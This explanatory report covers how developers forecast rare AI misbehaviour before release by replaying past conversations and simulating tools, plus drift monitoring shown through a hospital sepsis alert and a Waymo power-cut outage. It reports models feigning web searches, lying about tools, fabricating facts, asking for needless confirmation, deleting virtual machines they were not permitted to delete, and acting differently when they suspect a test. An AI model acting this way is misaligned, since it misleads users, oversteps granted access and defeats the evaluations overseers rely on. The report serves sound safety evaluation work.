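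On a small story-writing model, 40 runs gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 for a toxic story, close to the 1.24 in 100,000 measured from about a million ordinary answers. But individual runs typically differed from the average by more than the probability itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Its clearer advantage is that developers can reuse the answers if they later broaden their definition of harm. In one such test, its estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while two methods trained to produce the original kind of harm underestimated the probability by about 60%.

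Xun, Johnson and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *PosteriorBench*, in November 2026. They collected a billion answers from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 prompts. This gave them reliable probabilities for 21 pairings of a prompt with a behaviour, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The probabilities ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then asked whether any method could, with little compute, produce examples of the behaviour like those the original model occasionally writes.

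None of the three methods could do this. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the examples were unrealistic and stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training the model on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million runs, most of which were needed to find the examples. Altering the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues had done, produced the behaviour often enough on 12 of the 21 tasks. It always worked for swearing but always failed for goblins, so its success with harmful requests may not carry over to other behaviours.

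Xun and colleagues also used these methods to estimate the probabilities. In the main comparison, the best method was wrong by an average factor of about four after about four million runs. Plain counting would have been more accurate, because four million ordinary answers would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate its probability to within about 16%. The methods based on instructions, which take less compute, were wrong by factors of roughly 20 to 90.

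Large services need estimates for much rarer outputs. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so an output with a probability of one in a billion would appear two or three times a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and proposes a better way to score such estimates. Checking estimates of the smallest of these probabilities by counting is impractical, because finding 500 examples of a one-in-a-billion output, about the number that Xun and colleagues had for their rarest behaviours, would take about 500 billion answers.

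Most of these experiments also concern single replies, whereas an AI agent may take many steps before it does harm. Xun and colleagues illustrate why rare behaviour matters with the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test in 2026. Angell and colleagues give a formula that extends importance sampling to conversations with several turns. It requires a simulated user to reply to the model, so the estimate would also depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real ones.

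## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

A forecast based on test queries can be wrong if real users send different ones. A company that runs a popular chat service can reduce that risk by testing its next model on conversations users had with the previous one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the rates of misbehaviour OpenAI measured after release.

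Replaying past conversations uses situations that users have already created, so nobody has to list them in advance. The forecast still assumes that the new model's conversations are exchangeable with the old model's.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare two mortgages, then asks what would happen if interest rates rose. OpenAI strips identifying details from the conversation and deletes everything after the second question, leaving what is called the prefix. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. OpenAI draws prefixes at random from recent conversations, so unusual requests appear about as often as they did in real use.

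An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, sets a fixed grading instruction for each kind on the list, and has another language model grade every reply. If 20 of 200,000 replies falsely claim that the model is working on something in the background, the forecast is 10 per 100,000 replies. After release, the same grader grades a sample of the new model's real replies, and OpenAI compares the observed rate with the forecast.

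The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay can't show how a user would respond to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

Using one grader for both the predicted and observed rates makes the comparison fair, but it does not test the grader's accuracy. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could look perfect even though both rates were half their true value. For deceptive behaviour, the graders also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, so they would miss intentions that the model did not write down.

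### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to lying about the results of a search.

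The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these April forecasts, which were blind but not strictly made in advance.

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also score well. The individual errors are therefore more informative. For GPT-5.4, half of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate, and 15 were within a factor of two. The other five were all underestimates, which are more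 dangerous than overestimates in a safety test.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
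| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Cases per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 behaviours, from Williams and colleagues. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.*

It takes much less work to forecast that nothing will change. Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's also gives a median error of about 1.5, and its worst error is a factor of about five, compared with 21 for the simulation. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this baseline, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. That average depends heavily on two common behaviours. The simulation did very well on lying about tools and very badly on fabricated facts.

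Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast for 8. Developers most want to know about these changes, but selecting them afterwards favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast was bound to be wrong for them. Before release, nobody knows which behaviours will change this much. A developer who compared the GPT-5.4 forecast with GPT-5.2's actual rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall to a sixth of its old level, but it tripled.

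The other baseline was OpenAI's test on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. The rate of one of these changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes correctly 84% of the time.

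The challenging prompts also predicted GPT-5.4's rates less accurately for six of the nine behaviours. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release did not clearly beat either baseline.

### Finding calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no test was designed to detect it. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so a replay before release would have revealed it. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations with these models.

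One retrospective success is limited evidence, and this was an easy case. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Finding a behaviour is also easier than forecasting how common it will be, and the later forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21.

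For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kind of misalignment, and Williams and colleagues concluded that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. But the conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least 10 times, and calculator hacking is too common to test that assumption.

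### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because users say different things to the new model than in the replayed conversations, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions the model runs in once deployed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release.

The environment error is the difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's actual rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the simulation. The prefix error is the difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and replaying it on its own. Written as ratios, the two multiply:

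full forecast error = environment error × prefix error

Suppose a behaviour actually occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 shows it 10 times per 100,000 when replayed on its own conversations and 15 times when replayed on GPT-5.2's. The environment error is 10/20 = 0.5, the prefix error is 15/10 = 1.5, and the full error is 15/20 = 0.75. The forecast of 15 is only a quarter too low because the two errors partly cancel, and they could easily fail to cancel for the next model.

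Most of the large errors for GPT-5.4 came from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it.

Errors in software are easier to fix than errors caused by changes in what people ask. A developer can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, reported that such a check sometimes had significant biases. By June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gave a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also began forecasting changes by comparing a simulation of the new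 model with a simulation of the old one, so that biases affecting both would tend to cancel.

The same improvements made earlier forecasts harder to check. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the actual rates because the simulation had since changed too much. The GPT-5.4 results therefore come from an older version of the method than OpenAI now uses for releases.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

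Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent acts as well as writes. It may run hundreds of commands that read files, change them or contact other systems, and the result of each depends on the state of those systems at the time. Engineers usually can't recreate that state in full. They also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might delete data or leak a password during the test.

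OpenAI uses a second language model to supply the tools' responses. If the candidate asks to run a program's tests, this simulator can run them in an isolated copy of the code from the time of the original conversation. If the candidate contacts an outside service, the simulator can look up what the service returned in the original conversation, search a database of responses to similar requests, or query a read-only version of the service. The original conversation also helps the simulator reproduce unexpected tool failures, such as a dropped connection, which often lead models to misbehave.

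Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate. A language model judge was given the real and simulated continuations of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. Guessing would give 50%. For later models, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, it picked the simulated one about 42% of the time.

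A replay can fool a judge and still show the candidate misbehaving at the wrong rate. Better evidence comes from the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay predicted that it would take severely misaligned actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The prediction was somewhat easier to make, however, because some of the prefixes came from tasks that employees had already given to a near-final version of the same model.

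The simulation is weakest when the candidate model does something its predecessor did not, such as trying a new way around a restriction. The original conversation then contains little evidence of how the tools would have responded.

### Whether models recognise a replay

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, and ordinary safety tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 also rarely wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, or about how someone might grade or monitor it. On all these measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

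OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models.

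OpenAI checked whether this explained the improvement by removing every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. The check covers only suspicions the models wrote down, and OpenAI also found that Astra had more control than Sol over what its reasoning reveals. However, Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost exactly as often in the same replay as in real use, so the evidence is mixed. It seems safe to say that replaying chats largely hid the test from GPT-5.2, but that developers cannot assume the same for newer models using simulated tools.

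### The detection floor

A replay cannot reliably find behaviours that are rarer than about one in the number of replies it contains. If a behaviour occurs once in a million replies, the chance that it never appears in 200,000 is

(1 − 0.000001)^200,000 ≈ e^(−0.2) ≈ 82%

A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would appear about 100 times in 100 million replies, which ChatGPT handles in about an hour. By the rule of three, a replay would need about three million replies to have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

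OpenAI puts the lowest rate its experiments could detect at one in 200,000 messages. Forecasts just above that rate are based on very few cases. For example, the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremist content corresponds to two or three replies in 200,000.

More computing power lowers this floor only until the grader's false flags outnumber its true ones. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a behaviour that occurs once in a million will produce one true flag for every ten false ones, and people would have to read the flagged replies to tell them apart. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Developers can also extrapolate from the riskiest queries, as Jones and colleagues did.

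### When the conversations change

Old conversations cannot include requests that people make only because the new model exists. Suppose a candidate misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies to the kinds of request in the old conversations, and the replay measures this perfectly. The company then launches the model with a new feature that attracts 5% of all messages, and the model misbehaves in 400 of every 100,000 replies there. The overall rate is

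0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 400 = 29.5 per 100,000

This is almost three times the forecast. A shift between familiar uses is easier to handle, because the company can reweight the old conversations, as in Popov's weighted sum.

Users also adapt to a new model. They may trust a better one with longer or riskier tasks, and its answers will change what they ask next. The earlier turns of each conversation will differ too, because most of the earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from the old model. After release, the new model will have written those replies, including any mistakes it then admits or hides.

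The prefix errors for GPT-5.4 were modest, but the test was easy because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Agents that work for long periods may bring such a change. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and concluded that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

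Conditions shift even without a new model. The typical behaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, but it would not help with a use that begins on release day.

Developers could have a language model play the user to create conversations for uses that do not exist yet. Current simulated users are much wordier than real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that, for a customer-service agent, users wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. The simulation still identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, but swapped the middle two. That could be good enough for choosing between versions, but it is a weak basis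 for predicting how often something will go wrong.

### Replays with public data

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Volunteers had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have them published. This is also a tougher test of context change, because the users and the period differ from those of the GPT-5 models.

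Replaying WildChat conversations gave worse forecasts than replaying recent private ones, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75, but the forecasts were still useful. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replay correctly predicted which would misbehave more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the old models had never shown it (Sheahan and Carroll, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026).

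The predictions failed mainly where use has changed most. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving agents and tools, such as lying about tools or finished work, than for the other behaviours. Their average error for all misaligned behaviours was only 3.6, so a few extreme cases probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. Still, about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and such conversations provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

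Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by behaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact.

Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this means that ordinary chats provide evidence about dangerous behaviour or that Petri's overall scores mostly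 reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 might also rate other OpenAI models too leniently.

An outside evaluator with 100,000 conversations can count on seeing a behaviour only if it occurs at least three times per 100,000 replies. Extremist content in GPT-5.2 was rarer, at 0.9 per 100,000. An outsider also can't complete the method's last step, because only the company running the model can measure its actual rates after release. Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to check public datasets against their private records, as OpenAI did with WildChat, and to help build newer datasets that include long tasks and tools.

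## A hospital sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic

Forecasts from past traffic or past conversations fail if conditions change suddenly, so a deployed system also needs a way to detect the change. US hospitals faced this problem in the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 altered their mix of patients within weeks. Many used the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records software company Epic Systems released in 2018. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its score for each patient, from 0 to 100, estimates the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

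### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients triggered one. Three weeks after it, the hospitals had only 6,634 patients because they had cancelled elective surgery, but alerts had risen to 1,363 a day, or 21% of patients. Two weeks later, the share was 23%.

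Nurses at Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. A committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, worked on both papers.

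The papers differ on whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues call the extra alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that the cancelled operations had removed many healthier patients, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

Their figures show roughly how much each explanation contributed. If the 3,525 missing patients had been hospitalized and none had triggered an alert, the 953 alerts would have equaled 14% of 6,634 patients, so the missing patients can explain at most the rise from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day. Some of these may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

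Both explanations are forms of context change, which medical researchers call dataset shift. Let x be a patient's data and y be whether the patient develops sepsis. In a covariate shift, the mix of patients p(x) changes, but the chance of sepsis for a patient with given data, p(y|x), stays the same. Losing the healthier patients is an example. In concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes, so a patient with a temperature of 39°C no longer has the same chance of bacterial sepsis as before.

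### Checking one patient at a time

Out-of-distribution detection compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input differs too much. A simple version measures how far each patient's data lie from those of the most similar training patients. Developers can set the alarm threshold so that 99% of ordinary patients fall below it and the other 1% trigger false alarms.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the idea with software that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the design envelope of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but the software may not have learned the sign from a handful of training images. An alarm would be useful in both cases.

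COVID-19 patients were probably harder to detect this way. Fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen were common in hospitals before 2020, and often occurred together in patients with pneumonia. The virus was new, but a model from 2018 had no input for it. A monitor that checks only for listed conditions would also have missed the virus, just as Shakeri's monitor would miss smoke on a motorway.

### Why most alarms are false

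Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the envelope, and a monitor detects 95% of those but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are outside the envelope and 95 of them trigger an alarm. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

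Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely increase the share of alarms that are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to the sepsis alerts themselves. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022. At Michigan, 4.1% of the hospital visits analysed involved sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of those cases, the model also flagged about 17% of visits without sepsis, so only 13% of flagged visits involved sepsis. Staff who learn that most alerts are wrong may start to ignore them, a problem called alert fatigue.

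Even when most of a monitor's alarms are false, counting them can reveal a large change. The monitor in the example raises an alarm on 1.1% of inputs in normal conditions. If 20% of inputs were outside the envelope and the monitor still detected 95% of them, the alarm rate would rise to 19.8%, and 96% of the alarms would be correct.

### Watching the stream over time

Drift detection looks for such a change in a stream of inputs, outputs or errors. The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots a figure each week and flags any week outside fixed limits. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a sequential test, also takes earlier weeks into account by adding up small excesses that might each be due to chance.

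The 24 hospitals' figures can serve as an example. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%. To allow for ordinary variation, let the test count only the excess over 9.5%. Each week it adds the new share x, subtracts 9.5 and resets any negative total to zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + x − 9.5)

The test raises an alarm when the sum passes 2. A lower threshold would give faster warnings but more false alarms.

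| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients with an alert | Excess over 9.5% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −1 | 8.8% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0 to 6 | 9.4% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 7 to 13 | 10.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 14 to 20 | 15.2% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 21 to 27 | 20.5% | 11.0 | 17.8 |

*Shares calculated from Wong and colleagues' 2021 counts. The sum never passed 0.1 in the eight weeks before the first case.*

The alarm comes at the end of day 20, at most about a week before Michigan switched off its alerts. A control chart would have been faster here, because the share passed the chart's usual upper limit of 10.3%, three standard deviations above the earlier average, in the week ending on day 13. CUSUM is more useful for small, lasting changes. If the share had risen to exactly 10% and stayed there, the control chart would never have flagged it, but the CUSUM running sum would have passed 2 in the fifth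 week.

This comparison makes both tests look better than they are, because it uses hindsight and an average over many hospitals. A typical hospital in the study had about 420 patients, so chance alone would move its daily share by about 1.4 percentage points. Changes were also less consistent at smaller hospitals than at large ones. Still, the calculation needs only counts of alerts and patients, and it could have given Michigan's committee a reason to investigate before the nurses' complaints became urgent.

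Slow changes are less likely to produce complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one.

A test on the number of alerts also cannot show whether they are correct. Suppose a hospital has 100 alerts a day, 15 of them correct. If a new disease with the same symptoms then replaces some of the sepsis cases, the hospital may still have 100 alerts a day, but with only 8 correct. Detecting that drop requires records of which patients had sepsis, and these arrive late and may be biased. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor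 to place those orders, making the alert look correct even if the patient doesn't have sepsis.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Five years after the pandemic began, few hospitals seemed to run tests like these routinely. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, most of whom knew of specific models that had failed. People had discovered nearly all the failures by chance or through improvised checks. One interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed. The interviewees were not a random sample, but a national survey also suggests that monitoring was limited. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, the survey found that 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing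 it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes more extensive monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, covering 17 medical-imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The monitoring combines checks on single inputs, such as an alert when images come from a new model of scanner, with weekly control charts and statistical comparisons of old and new data.

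The most visible problems it found were in the systems around the algorithms. The weekly runs of two algorithms fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software. Use of another algorithm peaked suddenly because one new user was clicking on the wrong results. Simple counts can therefore reveal serious faults, but these cases are weak evidence that the same charts would reveal a gradual loss of accuracy.

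US regulation still concentrates on the period before release. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers can now get advance approval for planned updates, but that helps less with unforeseen changes. The FDA also has no authority over some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

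FDA acknowledged the gap in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which noted that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions and asked how hospitals and companies detect drift. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, some companies replied that existing quality rules were enough. Those rules rely partly on complaints, which worked at Michigan, but only after weeks of extra alerts.

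Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

### When every hospital changes at once

Running a model in 24 hospitals instead of one gives more evidence about the rate of local problems, such as faulty software updates, but not about the rate of events that affect every hospital at once. The eight stable weeks before the first COVID-19 case amount to 192 hospital-weeks, so by the rule of three, the rate of local disruptions was probably below 1.6% per hospital per week. For an event that affects every hospital, the same record covers only eight weeks, and the upper bound on its chance is about 31% a week, which is too high to be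 informative.

Adding hospitals does not improve that second figure. Ten years of records from every hospital in the country would still cover only ten years of exposure to pandemics. The records also could not have shown how the model would respond to a disease that did not yet exist. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of models at a German hospital, similarly notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change, so developers could adjust their models only afterwards.

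Records from many hospitals make it easier to find out why alerts have risen. A rise at only one hospital is likely due to a local fault, while a rise at all of them probably comes from the shared software or from something outside the hospitals. But a monitor that only compared each hospital with the others would have missed much of the change in 2020, because the average across hospitals changed too. A monitor therefore also has to compare each hospital with its own past.

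The first version of Epic's model used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, so every hospital shared its weaknesses. Hospitals can train the second version on their own patients, which should make some errors less alike across hospitals. Local training would not have prevented this problem, because every hospital's training data would have come from before the pandemic. A single cause that affects many systems at once can also overload the fallback, as happened when a power cut stopped Waymo's taxis in San Francisco.

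### Falling back on unaided clinicians

When Michigan switched off the alerts, doctors and nurses had to recognise sepsis without them. Hospitals had worked that way for decades, but this fallback still requires someone with the authority to switch off the model, a way for staff to report problems, and clinicians with enough time and skill to find the patients the model would have flagged. Michigan had the first two, but the surge that had made the alerts unmanageable also left staff with less time.

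Switching off the alerts probably did little harm in this case. MedCity News (2021) reported on a separate Michigan study in which the model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of hospitalized patients but offered little benefit over normal practice. Switching off a better system could do more harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. If the alerts caused that whole difference, removing them would raise the risk by about 23%.

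Neither paper on the Michigan case describes a rehearsal or reports how patients fared after the alerts stopped. The papers show that the hospital could switch the model off, but not how well the fallback worked.

The fallback may also weaken as people use the software. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists became worse at detecting breast cancer when they relied too heavily on a computer aid. Hospitals can come to depend on sepsis alerts too. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of Epic's model silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff, but they could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Michigan was using the alerts again by then.

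Accidental failures give some idea of how much extra work a fallback requires. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists correct an algorithm's outlines of arteries in the head and neck before making 3D images. When the algorithm failed and they had to start from scratch, the median time to finish rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The algorithm runs about 159 times a week, so a complete outage could add up to 66 hours of work a week. A manager could use that figure to plan staffing before an outage.

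A hospital could rehearse the loss of its sepsis alerts by hiding them on a few wards for a week while the model kept calculating scores. Engineers similarly inject faults into a vehicle to test whether it can stop safely. The hospital could then check how long patients with high scores had waited for treatment. Each extra hour is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. To limit the risk, a senior nurse could watch the hidden scores and step in if staff missed someone.

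Such a drill could reveal delays and confusion about who does what, but it could not show whether deaths changed. Michigan had 1,345 visits involving sepsis in four months of the 2026 study, and 97 of those patients died in hospital. Even a week without alerts across the whole hospital would include only about 78 sepsis cases and six deaths. A 23% increase in deaths would add one or two, too few to distinguish from chance.

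Regular practice may be easier to arrange for software that works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that AI has classed as normal. This is meant to check the AI, but it would also give radiologists some practice at the task they would have to take over. Neither these readings nor a drill in an ordinary week would show how staff would cope in a pandemic, with colleagues off sick and wards full of patients with an unfamiliar disease.

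## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe. By early evening, requests were arriving faster than people could answer them, and cars were stopped in the road waiting for replies.

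### Hour by hour

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. When its software is uncertain, a car sends a request to remote assistance and stays where it is until someone replies, usually promptly. In a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) explained how this process failed during the power cut. The city replied on 13 February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which includes records from city dispatchers, firefighters and transport staff.

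| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
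| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a street near a fire |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

*Times from Waymo and SFMTA.*

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the other cases, of which there were at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

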